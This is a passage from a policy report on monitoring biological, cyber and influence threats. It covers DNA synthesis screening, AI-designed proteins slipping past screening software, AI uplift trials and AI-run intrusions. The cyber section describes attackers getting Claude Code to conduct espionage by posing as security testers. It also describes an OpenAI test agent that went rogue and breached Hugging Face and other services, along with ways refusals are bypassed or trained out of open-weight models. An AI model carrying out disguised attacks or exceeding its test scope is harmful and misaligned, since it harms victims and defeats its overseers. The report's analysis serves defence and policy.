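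*Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report on biological security (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), treats COVID-19 as a stress test that existing monitoring failed, and proposes a system that runs continuously. The estimates above support using several methods together, since wastewater testing finds infections that hospitals miss but barely picks up some illnesses that hospitals see. They also suggest that for a fast-spreading disease, an alarm will usually come after hundreds or thousands of infections. The outcome then depends on how quickly officials believe the alarm and act on it.

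### Natural, accidental or deliberate

An outbreak alarm does not show whether someone caused the illness deliberately. In 1984, followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh put salmonella in restaurant salad bars in The Dalles, Oregon, to keep voters at home during a local election. The attack sickened 751 people. Health officials investigated promptly and blamed poor hygiene among restaurant workers. The contamination was found to be deliberate a year later, when Rajneesh accused former aides and police found the same strain in the group's laboratory.

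Genetic analysis can sometimes show that a person has altered an organism. Analysts compare its genome with those of natural relatives and look for genes that do not belong there, or for standard pieces of DNA that laboratories use as tools. The US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, has paid for software to automate this. But some editing methods leave no obvious sign of where DNA was joined, and natural viruses also exchange genes and mutate. AI-designed organisms may complicate the comparison further. In August 2026 Lewis and the chair of the Geneva talks both drew attention to reports that researchers had used AI to design new viruses. Lewis notes that these viruses attack only bacteria such as *E. coli*. A genome with no close natural relative would look odd, but scientists also keep discovering odd-looking natural viruses.

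A biological weapon need not be genetically engineered. In 2016 scientists reconstructed the genome of the Sverdlovsk anthrax from tissue samples the pathologists had saved. It closely resembled natural strains and showed no sign of genetic modification. If investigators in 1979 had had modern sequencing and relied on it alone, they might have concluded that the outbreak was natural.

Evidence of engineering would not establish intent either, since thousands of laboratories modify organisms for medicine and research. But it might help investigators identify the laboratory. In a public competition in 2020, teams trained AI models to predict which laboratory had designed a piece of engineered DNA. The best models included the right laboratory in their top ten guesses more than 90% of the time. However, the data came from laboratories that share their designs openly, so a secret weapons laboratory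 would not be among the possible answers.

Investigators therefore need other evidence to connect an organism to a person. After the 2001 letters, the FBI used rare mutations in the anthrax to trace it to a flask at a US Army laboratory, and in 2008 it named Bruce Ivins, a scientist there, as the attacker. Ivins died by suicide before prosecutors could bring charges. A National Academies panel found in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax in the letters had come from. The FBI's case also relied on laboratory access records, Ivins's late-night working hours and his emails. The origin of COVID-19 remains disputed for a similar reason. In 2021 most US intelligence agencies judged, with low confidence, that nobody had engineered the virus, but that left open whether it reached people from an animal or through a laboratory accident. Early patient records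 and laboratory logs would help answer that question, but the government of the country where the outbreak began controls access to them, as in Sverdlovsk.

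## Ordering DNA: screening as the checkpoint for small biological efforts

A small group trying to cause an outbreak would need much less than Biopreparat or Aum Shinrikyo had. Aerial imagery could not distinguish a rented room with a freezer and some second-hand equipment from other rented rooms, and inspectors would have no reason to visit it.

Such groups have mostly failed so far. Aum tried biological weapons before sarin, and in 1993 its members sprayed anthrax bacteria from the roof of a Tokyo building. Neighbours complained of the smell but did not fall ill, because the group had used a harmless vaccine strain. Investigators identified the smell only after the subway attack. *AI and the Evolution of Biological National Security Risks* (2024), a study from the Washington think tank CNAS, attributes the limited success of such attempts to the difficulty of making and handling biological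 weapons.

Satellites and inspectors are unlikely to notice a small laboratory, so attention has moved to synthetic DNA, one of the things its owner may have to buy. DNA is a chain built from four kinds of chemical unit, called nucleotides, which biologists write as letters. A customer can type a sequence of letters into a company's website and receive the matching DNA by post. In 2002 scientists in New York state used DNA made this way to build a working poliovirus from its published sequence. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the first efforts to prevent misuse to that experiment. Within a few years, private developers had written software that DNA companies could use voluntarily to check their orders.

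An observer can learn more from a DNA order than from a fermenter, because the sequence is evidence of what the buyer wants to make. The company making the DNA already has to read the sequence, so screening need not reveal much that the customer had kept from the company. This largely avoids the problem with inspecting drug factories, where visitors may learn trade secrets.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, calls screening a "critical chokepoint", though it doesn't quite meet the strict definition because some routes to a biological weapon bypass it. The Rajneesh group got its salmonella from a medical supply company, and the FBI traced the 2001 anthrax to an army laboratory. Screening matters most for organisms that are hard to get any other way, such as the smallpox virus, which is officially kept in only two laboratories.

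### What happens to an order

The supplier first checks who the buyer is, whether they belong to a real institution and whether their work explains the purchase. Under US guidance from 2024, suppliers were also supposed to ask whether the buyer would pass the DNA on and, if so, to check the recipient, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.

Software then compares the order with a database of "sequences of concern", stretches of DNA linked to dangerous organisms or toxins. The 2024 guidance had suppliers examine 200 letters at a time. The current American policy applies to orders of 50 letters or more, while the genome of the COVID-19 virus has roughly 30,000. A lower limit catches more sequences of concern but also produces more false matches, because harmless organisms share many short stretches with dangerous ones.

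A match therefore goes to a biologist at the company, who checks what the sequence does and whether the customer has a good reason to want it. Many do, since people who develop vaccines and diagnostic tests work with genes from dangerous organisms. The biologist may contact the customer or the safety officer at the customer's institution, and the company then ships, refuses or reports the order.

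Finally, American policy now requires suppliers to keep screening records and customer correspondence for at least eight years, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026). If an outbreak later looks suspicious, investigators can search these records for anyone who ordered matching DNA. The anthrax inquiry relied on laboratory logs similarly.

Voluntary screening can fail badly, as a test in 2023 showed. With the FBI's approval, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ordered disguised pieces of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them. The buyer was a genuine organisation, which gave the suppliers some reason to trust it. But it did no laboratory work, so a careful check of the customer should have raised questions even if the software missed the sequence.

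### Who has to screen

For most of the past two decades, screening was voluntary. Many of the largest suppliers belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in 2009 whose members agree to check both customers and sequences. Screening costs them money that less careful competitors can avoid spending, which is one reason several big companies now want a law that covers all suppliers.

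The United States has gone part of the way. A framework issued in April 2024 told federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen, but largely let suppliers vouch for themselves. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace it. The new policy appeared on 5 November 2026, fifteen months after the deadline in the order, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

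Under the policy, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. NIST will also test suppliers and software with mock attacks. The software's operators must report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. The health department will publish a list of certified suppliers.

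A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. The government can also use the law against defrauding it. But the requirements take effect in stages and do not apply in full until October 2027, and NIST's duties depend on funding. Drew Endy of Stanford University doubts that NIST will have enough money to do so much work in so little time, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report that draws on coverage in *Science*.

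The policy's largest gap is that it does not cover buyers who take no federal research money. Private companies, privately funded laboratories and individuals can still buy from a supplier that does no screening. A supplier that also serves federally funded buyers may screen every customer, since running two systems is awkward, but one that sells only to private buyers has little reason to start. A small group planning an attack would probably not be using a federal grant, so the policy will reach the people of most concern only if it leads suppliers to screen their other customers too. Kevin Esvelt of MIT hopes it will, but warns that the 50-letter minimum leaves shorter pieces of DNA unchecked.

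Congress could close the main gap. In January 2026 Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which would require the Commerce Department to write binding rules. According to a Washington Examiner opinion article, *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, the bill would cover every supplier that sells to American customers and add audits and mock attacks. A second bill is before the House. In November NTI urged Congress to combine the two bills and pass the result early in its next term, which begins in January 2027.

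The European Union has proposed a broader law but has not yet passed it. The Biotech Act, which the European Commission put forward in December 2025, would make screening mandatory and require sellers to establish who their customers are and why they need the products, according to IQVIA's *The EU's Biotech Act proposal* (2026). The text, published by the Council of the European Union, describes existing national screening rules as "divergent or absent". In June 2026 ministers agreed on a companion directive but remained divided over the Act itself because they disagreed about how long drug companies should keep their monopolies, according to Euronews' *Drug monopoly extension splits EU ministers in Biotech Act debate* (2026). This dispute may delay the screening rules, even though few people oppose them.

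Britain published voluntary guidance in October 2024 recommending similar steps for suppliers and their customers. China's 2021 Biosecurity Law requires buyers to register purchases of certain important equipment and biological materials, and bars individuals from owning them. The law does not itself require DNA companies to screen each order, but some large Chinese suppliers do so as members of the industry consortium.

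DNA is easy to mail across borders, so weak rules in one country affect others. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects American requirements to spread through trade, because foreign companies that want American customers would have to meet them. This could work faster than a treaty, but it would not affect suppliers that do not want American customers.

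Sentinel Bio, a foundation that funds work in this area, wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, add that 90% of suppliers should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests, and that would-be attackers should not know which suppliers might let an order through. The second aim is hard to reconcile with a public list of certified suppliers, which honest researchers need in order to follow the American rules.

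### AI-designed proteins and the screening software

Even a supplier that checks every order depends on its software to recognise a dangerous sequence. Traditional software looks for resemblance to known organisms and toxins. Scientists use AI tools to design proteins, the molecules that many genes encode, for medicines and industrial enzymes. These tools can also propose sequences that don't resemble known dangerous ones but may have the same function.

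In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that four DNA-screening programs had missed many proteins of concern that the team had redesigned with AI. Before publishing, the researchers worked with the software's developers on a patch, which the developers then distributed to suppliers. The patched programs caught on average about 97% of the redesigned proteins that seemed most likely to work. The team also restricted access to its most sensitive data.

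The remaining 3% or so doesn't measure how many usable weapons would get through, because the researchers made none of the proteins and relied on computer predictions of which might work. A protein is also much less than a complete virus. But the study showed that AI could weaken a safeguard without anyone noticing, and that the people responsible for it could fix much of the problem once they knew.

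A follow-up tested the repaired programs on shorter fragments of redesigned proteins. Horvitz (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, reports that two of the four could reliably detect fragments as short as 50 letters without further changes. Upgraded versions of the other two also did better. This is encouraging for the new American policy, which uses the same minimum length. Horvitz still wants developers to find other ways of screening, since a method that depends on resemblance will have less resemblance to detect as designs move further from anything in nature.

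AI tools could add a hidden watermark that identifies the proteins they design as AI-made. Google DeepMind has built a trial version, called SynthID Bio, that does this without making the proteins work less well, according to NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility*. A DNA company that found the watermark would know where the design came from, but it could conclude very little from a missing one, because the designer might have used a tool that does not add watermarks.

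### Machines and laboratories that bypass the seller

All of this assumes that a company makes the DNA, but researchers can make their own with a benchtop synthesiser, a machine that fits on a laboratory table. The supplier knows who bought the machine and perhaps its chemical refills, but not necessarily which sequences buyers make with it. Many of these machines produce only short pieces of DNA, which someone with the right skills still has to join together.

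The new American policy requires new DNA synthesisers to block any job that verified screening software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline work. The 2024 framework covered the sale of such machines but did not include this requirement. According to 王, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University warns that many older machines remain in use, and that the policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy them back or exchange them. The proposed EU law would also cover benchtop machines, according to White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*.

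Export controls cover only some of this equipment. The Australia Group's list includes automated synthesisers that can make continuous DNA longer than 1,500 letters with few errors. Machines that make only shorter pieces fall below that limit, and domestic sales need no export licence. The Federation of American Scientists' *Securing Cell-Free Biomanufacturing as a Strategic National Capability* (2026) describes DNA screening and export controls as the main regulatory safeguards against making harmful agents from scratch, but warns that governments lack the capacity to enforce them as making such agents gets easier.

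At remotely operated laboratories, often called cloud laboratories, robots and technicians carry out experiments that customers specify over the internet, and the customers receive the results. An export control on laboratory robots does little to prevent misuse of these laboratories, because the robots stay in place and the customer may receive only data. In 2024 CNAS found that most cloud laboratories screened orders for malicious work but some did not.

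AI makes these laboratories more useful to people who lack practical skills. In early 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that the model GPT-5, connected to Ginkgo's automated laboratory, had designed about 36,000 reactions, interpreted the results, and cut the cost of making a test protein by 40%. The work was harmless. Ginkgo's staff still prepared materials and looked after the equipment, but machines did most of the handling, which is where beginners usually go wrong.

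A cloud laboratory could also be a better checkpoint than a DNA company. Its operator can see the whole experiment, including what the customer does with the DNA, and its machines record each step. The Frontier Model Forum lists licences and compulsory security audits for these laboratories among the possible safeguards. Without such requirements, how well this checkpoint works depends on how closely each operator chooses to examine its customers' experiments.

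### Can a chatbot teach laboratory work?

In 2023 Rocco Casagrande, a former UN weapons inspector, carried a dozen test tubes into a government building next to the White House. The tubes held ingredients that could cause a deadly pandemic if assembled correctly, and Casagrande said an AI chatbot had supplied the recipe, according to Hersman and Nelson. The demonstration alarmed officials, but because Casagrande is a trained scientist, it did not show whether a beginner could assemble the ingredients.

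Between June and August 2025, the research organisation Active Site ran a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. It gave 77 of them access to language models, while the other 76 had only the internet. Everyone worked in a real laboratory on tasks that together represented the process of producing a virus from its genetic code.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without it, but even that could have been due to chance. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6 times.

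These results rule out a dramatic effect for those beginners and those models, but AI may still have made a difference. So few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the completion rate. The AI group also tended to get further through the tasks, which would matter to someone who could practise for longer than one summer.

Written tests have found much larger effects. In December 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that beginners with a language model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virology protocol as beginners with only the internet. A study published in early 2026 by the companies and researchers behind several biology tests found that beginners with AI were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as those without it, and that on some tests they did better than experts working without AI.

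The gap between the two kinds of trial is consistent with tacit knowledge being a real barrier. A model can write good instructions for keeping cells alive, but the user still has to notice when the cells look unhealthy and describe the problem well enough to get useful advice. People may get better at this with practice, and models that interpret photographs or video could help them spot problems.

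The main reason for caution about the laboratory trial is that its participants used models from mid-2025, which are now well behind the best available. A weak result from those models is little evidence about a system that can correct its own mistakes over a long project. But better scores on written tests do not prove that newer models would close the gap, since the 2025 models already did well on such tests.

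The trial also left out much of what a real attacker would face. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, so it could not measure whether AI helps someone get past a DNA company's checks. It also did not test experienced biologists, whom the experts surveyed by Bajema and Zarka expected to gain more from AI than novices. A trained scientist who is stuck on one difficult step may need only a little help.

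### What AI developers say and do

AI companies have been more concerned about serious uplift than the laboratory results alone would require. In July 2023 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told the US Senate of a "substantial risk" that within two to three years AI would greatly widen the range of people able to carry out a large biological attack. That period has passed and no such attack has come to light, but the forecast was about ability, which is much harder to observe.

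When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it reported a trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with the model scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those with only the internet. Anthropic said it could no longer rule out that the model needed stricter protection, and applied it as a precaution. OpenAI did the same for its ChatGPT agent in July 2025, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. The companies have good access to their own models and test results, but they choose which tests to run and what to publish. Hersman and Nelson point out that some companies report on pandemic risks without saying whether their models could help with chemical weapons.

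AI developers' safeguards include removing dangerous material from training data, training the model to refuse harmful requests, and running separate software that checks questions and answers. Developers can also look for suspicious patterns across an account's history, or give verified researchers access that the public does not have. A company that does this is screening its customers and their requests much as a DNA supplier screens customers and orders.

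The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges weaknesses in these safeguards. Filtering the training data may also remove knowledge that helps vaccine researchers, and a model may still infer some of the missing facts. Users sometimes find wording that gets past a refusal, and further training can remove a model's tendency to refuse. Monitoring may miss a harmful project when each question looks innocent, and it can block legitimate scientists.

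Most of these controls also depend on the model running on the developer's computers. Some companies release models with open weights, meaning that anyone can download the trained parameters and the company cannot recall them. A downloaded model may still refuse a request, but whoever downloaded it can retrain it to comply.

A DNA supplier can screen an order regardless of which AI model, if any, helped prepare it. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined scientists and DNA manufacturers in signing a letter that called for mandatory screening and record-keeping, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The manufacturers signed even though the request suits the AI companies by placing part of the burden on DNA suppliers.

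## Cyberattacks: AI-run intrusions and the failure of export control

The tools for breaking into a computer network are free to download and run on ordinary computers, so an attacker does not have to order anything comparable to synthetic DNA. Many cyberattacks are therefore purely digital harms, meaning damage done through computers and networks by someone who needs no special material, site or equipment. Nearly all the evidence they leave is in the records of the victim or of the companies whose services the attacker used.

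### The espionage campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in accounts using Claude Code, a tool that lets its model Claude write and run software. Over the next ten days its investigators found that the account holders were trying to break into about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes "a handful of successful intrusions", in which the attackers stole data. The company blamed a group sponsored by the Chinese state but did not publish its evidence.

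Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and then stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each intrusion. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next stage. Claude also mistakenly reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as secret, so the operators had to check its results.

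Account activity exposed the campaign. At the campaign's peak, Claude received thousands of requests, often several per second, a rate no human team could have sustained. Satellite images and customs records would not have helped detect it. Only Anthropic could see the account records, and outsiders still depend on its description of them. Its first public summary gave the rate as thousands of requests per second, which the company corrected the next day.

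By the time the campaign was discovered, the attackers had taken data from some victims and had apparently passed their access on to other teams. Closing the accounts would not by itself have removed those teams from the victims' networks. The attackers had escaped detection long enough to launch the campaign by posing as security staff testing their clients' defences, a legitimate job that involves very similar requests. Anthropic has not said when the campaign began, so the length of the delay before discovery is unknown.

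### The cases of 2026

*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public tracker, lists 80 reported attacks involving AI in 2025 and 177 in 2026 up to 17 November. In 79 of the 2026 cases, AI reportedly carried out some of the attack itself instead of only assisting a person, compared with 13 in 2025. The tracker can include only attacks that somebody noticed and published, so part of the increase may come from people looking more closely.

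One of the best-documented cases began in July 2026, when Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, discovered that AI agents had broken into its systems. An agent is an AI system that can carry out a long series of actions by itself. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agents had spread through several groups of the company's computers over a weekend. Its AI-based monitoring software detected the intrusion by connecting signals in the security logs. Staff then used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. They reconstructed what the agents had done but could not identify who was responsible or which model the agents ran on.

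OpenAI later said that the agent was its own. It had broken in during security testing, according to *AI agent turns rogue in landmark cyber attack* (Moyo, 2026). *OpenAI says the rogue agent that hacked Hugging Face also breached other services* (Moon, 2026) reports that there were other victims. Hugging Face's detailed logs had not been enough to tell a developer's test from a criminal attack.

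Deliberate attacks have become cheap. On 25 September one hacker directed AI agents at more than 1,200 websites, and over the following weeks the agents broke into about 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere. Forlini (2026), in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*, puts the cost of the AI at about $5,000, or $50 per breach.

In November Google described what its analysts believe is the first cyberattack that AI ran from start to finish. Russian-speaking hackers used it against French media, entertainment and education websites (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). Hugging Face had described its July intrusion in almost the same terms, so "first" seems to apply only to deliberate attacks. Google also found that the hackers' tools gave up stealth for speed and left plenty of traces.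 Such an attack may be easier to notice than a careful human one, but defenders have less time to react.

*AI Agents Breached an Enterprise Network in 10 Hours* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes a case investigated by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. An attacker used AI agents to breach a company's network in under ten hours, compressing weeks of work into a day. Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, told ITPro about criminals who ran a mass campaign in six hours. At that speed, intruders may be gone before a company checks Friday's alarms on Monday. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious alarm reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week.

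AI has also made it harder to guess who is behind an attack. Investigators once treated a large, skilled operation as a sign of state backing, but Anthropic no longer considers that reliable. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers a Russian espionage group that targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them in Ukraine, and a Chinese-speaking group that targeted about 50 and included two undergraduates. It also covers a French-speaking activist who, working alone, took about 140,000 records from a political campaign platform, including people's political opinions.

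Most of these cases involved data theft or extortion. They are good evidence that attackers can now enter many networks quickly and cheaply, but weaker evidence that the same attackers could cause a nationwide blackout.

### What physical trace a cyber effort can leave

State hackers still work in offices, and other governments have sometimes watched them there. In 2018 Dutch journalists reported that their country's intelligence service had gained access to a security camera in a Moscow building and watched members of a Russian hacking group come and go. Anthropic linked the Russian campaign of 2026 to the same group, now often called Midnight Blizzard. Also in 2018, Dutch officers caught four Russian military intelligence officers in a hotel car park beside the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate, with equipment in their car for breaking into the inspectorate's wireless network.

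These were successes for counter-intelligence, which already had some idea where to look. From outside, a hacking group's office looks like any other office, and AI reduces the number of people who need to work there.

Rented servers leave a customer record and a payment, which police can sometimes trace. But attackers can replace servers quickly, or use other people's computers and accounts so that the physical footprint isn't their own. In one intrusion that Google investigated, the attacker entered a victim's cloud account and ran AI work on computers there, according to SecurityBrief US. The French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that software uses to log in to an AI service, so the requests appeared to come from the keys' owners.

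Sabotaging an industrial plant can require knowing how its particular machines will respond. The makers of Stuxnet, a malicious program that security researchers discovered in 2010, needed this knowledge to damage centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. In January 2011 the *New York Times* reported that Israel had tested the program at its Dimona nuclear site on centrifuges almost identical to Iran's. Later reporting described American tests on centrifuges that Libya had bought from the Khan network and then surrendered. Neither government has publicly admitted responsibility.

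A hall of copied centrifuges has a large physical footprint, but nobody is known to have spotted the copies before the attack, because they were inside secure government sites. The nuclear inspectors' cameras at Natanz recorded workers removing hundreds of centrifuges, but the images could not show why the machines had failed, and Iran's centrifuges also broke down without sabotage.

Some acts of sabotage don't need a replica. An attacker may be able to buy common industrial equipment second-hand, and one who only wants to stop a plant needs less precision than one who wants to damage it unnoticed. In one of Anthropic's cases, criminals who broke into an energy company claimed they could control the charging of electric cars in customers' homes, but Anthropic does not say whether this was true. AI could also reduce the need for test machines by improving simulations of industrial equipment,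 though there is no public case of this.

### How little new hardware an attacker may need

Two events in the autumn of 2026 suggest that monitoring computer purchases would not help much either. The first concerns RSA, a widely used encryption method that is secure because it is hard to split a very large number into its two prime factors. Researchers test RSA by trying to factor published challenge numbers, and from 2020 the record stood at 829 bits.

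The record for factoring RSA numbers was broken twice in September 2026, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). Eric Lu of Cognition factored an 862-bit number on 3 September, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number on 19 September. Both used AI agents to adapt existing open-source software to graphics processors, the chips that also run most AI models, and ran the calculations on otherwise idle machines.

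Most websites use 2,048-bit keys, which are far harder to break. But Weis warned that 1,024-bit keys, which some older systems still use, are now vulnerable to many organisations with data centres full of graphics processors. These organisations already have the hardware for other reasons, so an inspector would see no delivery or new building, and could not tell this calculation from any other without examining the software.

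The second event was the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro by the Chinese company Moonshot on 23 October. Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The filtered model still scored 48 points higher than its predecessor, which had scored 33%.

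The small effect is unsurprising because finding a flaw in a program takes much the same understanding as writing or repairing one, and customers pay for that understanding. A test score does not show how a model would perform against a well-defended network. But on 4 November Moonshot published the model's weights (Sebastian Raschka, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, 2026). Anyone can now retrain the model and run it on a rented server, where Moonshot cannot monitor it. Chip controls may slow the training of future models, but they cannot withdraw the weights already published.

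### Export controls on intrusion software

The main attempt to control hacking tools as goods comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that keeps common lists of weapons and dual-use items for export licensing. In December 2013 it added items related to "intrusion software", meaning programs that evade a device's protections to take data or change how the device works. European companies had been selling such spyware to governments that used it against dissidents.

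The new entries covered the systems for creating, delivering and operating intrusive programs, and the technology for developing them. They excluded the programs themselves, because a control on those would have applied to anyone who carried an infected laptop abroad.

Security researchers objected that this described their own work. They write programs that break into a system to prove that a flaw exists, and they send the details to colleagues and manufacturers in other countries, often urgently. Requiring a licence for each exchange would delay repairs. The US Commerce Department proposed rules in May 2015, received more than 200 comments, most of them critical, and withdrew the proposal. Later that year, Hewlett-Packard pulled out because of legal complications from a hacking contest in Tokyo, where researchers demonstrate flaws so that manufacturers can fix them.

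In December 2017 the members exempted technical exchanges for reporting flaws and responding to attacks. American rules took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original decision, with a broad exception for ordinary security work.

The controls have had some effect on the companies they were written for. In 2016 Italy withdrew the general export licence of Hacking Team, a Milan spyware company, after leaked files revealed that its customers included Sudan. Such a company has an office, contracts and a government that can punish it. But governments can also use licensing to approve sales. Israel, which is not a member but has its own export controls, licensed foreign sales of the spyware Pegasus, which researchers later found on the phones of journalists and activists.

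The Wassenaar controls are nearly irrelevant to AI-run intrusions. The espionage group of 2025 relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools, and the arrangement exempts software that is freely available to the public. The AI model was a commercial service that the group reached over the internet. Spies and criminals do not apply for licences anyway. China is not a member of the arrangement, while Russia is and can block additions to the control list because members decide by consensus. Governments narrowed the rules because of researchers' objections, but stricter rules would have failed here too, because export control depends on a buyer who needs something from a seller, and these attackers could download most of what they used.

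### UN norms without inspectors

In 2015 a group of government experts at the United Nations agreed on eleven voluntary norms for state conduct in cyberspace, and the General Assembly called on all members to be guided by them. Under these norms, for instance, states should not damage one another's critical infrastructure or knowingly let attackers use their territory. That December, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

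Ukraine could complain that the norms had been broken, but there was no inspectorate it could ask to investigate. In July 2025 UN members agreed to set up a permanent forum on the subject. They will be able to discuss such incidents there, but the forum will have no power to investigate them.

There seems to be little that inspectors could usefully check. Unlike a missile, which still works after an inspector has counted it, a secret software flaw loses most of its value once the other side knows about it, because the manufacturer can repair it. A government therefore cannot show inspectors its best cyber weapons without giving them up. Vaynman and Volpe put cyber weapons in their "dead zone" for arms control partly because inspections would reveal too much.

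### Watching how people use AI models

AI developers can do some of the work that inspectors cannot. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse, which it found through automated checks and its own investigations. A developer has an advantage over a victim because it may see an attack being prepared and can connect attempts against many organisations, each of which would notice only the attempts against itself.

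But the company can see only how its own models are used. The system that Google described in November combined commercial models with others that the hackers ran themselves, and the hacker who attacked 1,200 websites used both DeepSeek's models and Claude Code. Stolen API keys hide the user's identity. It is also impossible to tell from the number of banned accounts how many the company missed.

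Publication is also voluntary. Unlike states with nuclear material, AI developers have no worldwide duty to report what they find. *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026) notes that the September report included technical clues that other defenders can search for, but no figures for the overall scale of misuse. David Agranovich, a former US security official who now works at Google, warned that companies will stop sharing such findings unless governments encourage or require it.

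### Vetted access to the strongest models

Another approach is to give the most capable hacking models only to users the developer has vetted. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic's November announcement, describes two versions of the same underlying model. Fable is generally available but has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

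The aim is to let defenders find and repair flaws before attackers have equally good tools. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos models in the cases it described in September, which is mildly encouraging but covers only what the company noticed. Criminals are also trying to get around the access restrictions. One Russian-speaking group attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model. It failed, but stole working API keys from at least one AI company.

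Safeguards that apply to unvetted users can also block defenders. When Hugging Face tried to use commercial models to analyse its intruder's commands, the safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers. Supporters of open models cite this case, while Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, has warned that such models could lead to widespread and devastating attacks. Both points are sound. Vetting defenders in advance would solve much of Hugging Face's problem, but a small company may not think to apply until it is under attack. The closed models' advantage is temporary in any case, since open models have been trailing the best closed ones by months rather than years.

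### Repairing flaws faster

Fixing a software flaw stops anyone from exploiting it, whichever AI model they use. In May 2026 Google found that a criminal group had an attack program that exploited a previously unknown flaw. Google believed AI had helped develop the program, which the group had planned to use widely. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* suggests that the discovery may have prevented this.

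Defenders increasingly need to patch software quickly. In August 2026, Google counted 22 zero-days, which are flaws that attackers exploit before the manufacturer knows about them. The monthly average was 11 earlier that year and eight in 2025. Better detection may explain some of the increase. Attackers can also learn where a flaw was from the published patch. After two flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, were patched, hundreds of supposed attack programs appeared within days. Most did not work, but an attacker needs only one that does. In April, Google's Sandra Joyce spoke of "a very big sense of urgency to patch very quickly" (Mitchell, 2026, *Google flags urgency as AI reshapes cyber threats*).

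AI can help manufacturers find flaws and write fixes, but computer owners still have to install the fixes. In May 2017 the malicious program WannaCry disrupted at least a third of the hospital trusts in England by exploiting a flaw for which Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier. Hospitals and factories often cannot switch off equipment at short notice to install fixes, and some industrial machines run for decades on software that nobody updates any more.

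Repairs also don't stop intruders who use stolen passwords and keys, which is how most of the intrusions in Anthropic's largest criminal case began. To catch these intruders, a company has to notice that someone with a valid login is behaving strangely. In one intrusion from that case, the victim had about three hours to notice before the intruder controlled its entire cloud system.

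## Influence operations: SIM farms and what platforms can see

Influence operations are covert campaigns to shape what people believe or how they vote. The organisers usually hide who they are and often pose as many different people. AI can now write their posts and run their accounts, and like hackers, they can work from ordinary computers. The main specialised hardware they use is the SIM farm, a set of devices that hold large numbers of SIM cards, the chips that give mobile phones their numbers. Its operators can send thousands of text messages at once and open online accounts for people who do not exist.

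### Two seizures in the autumn of 2025

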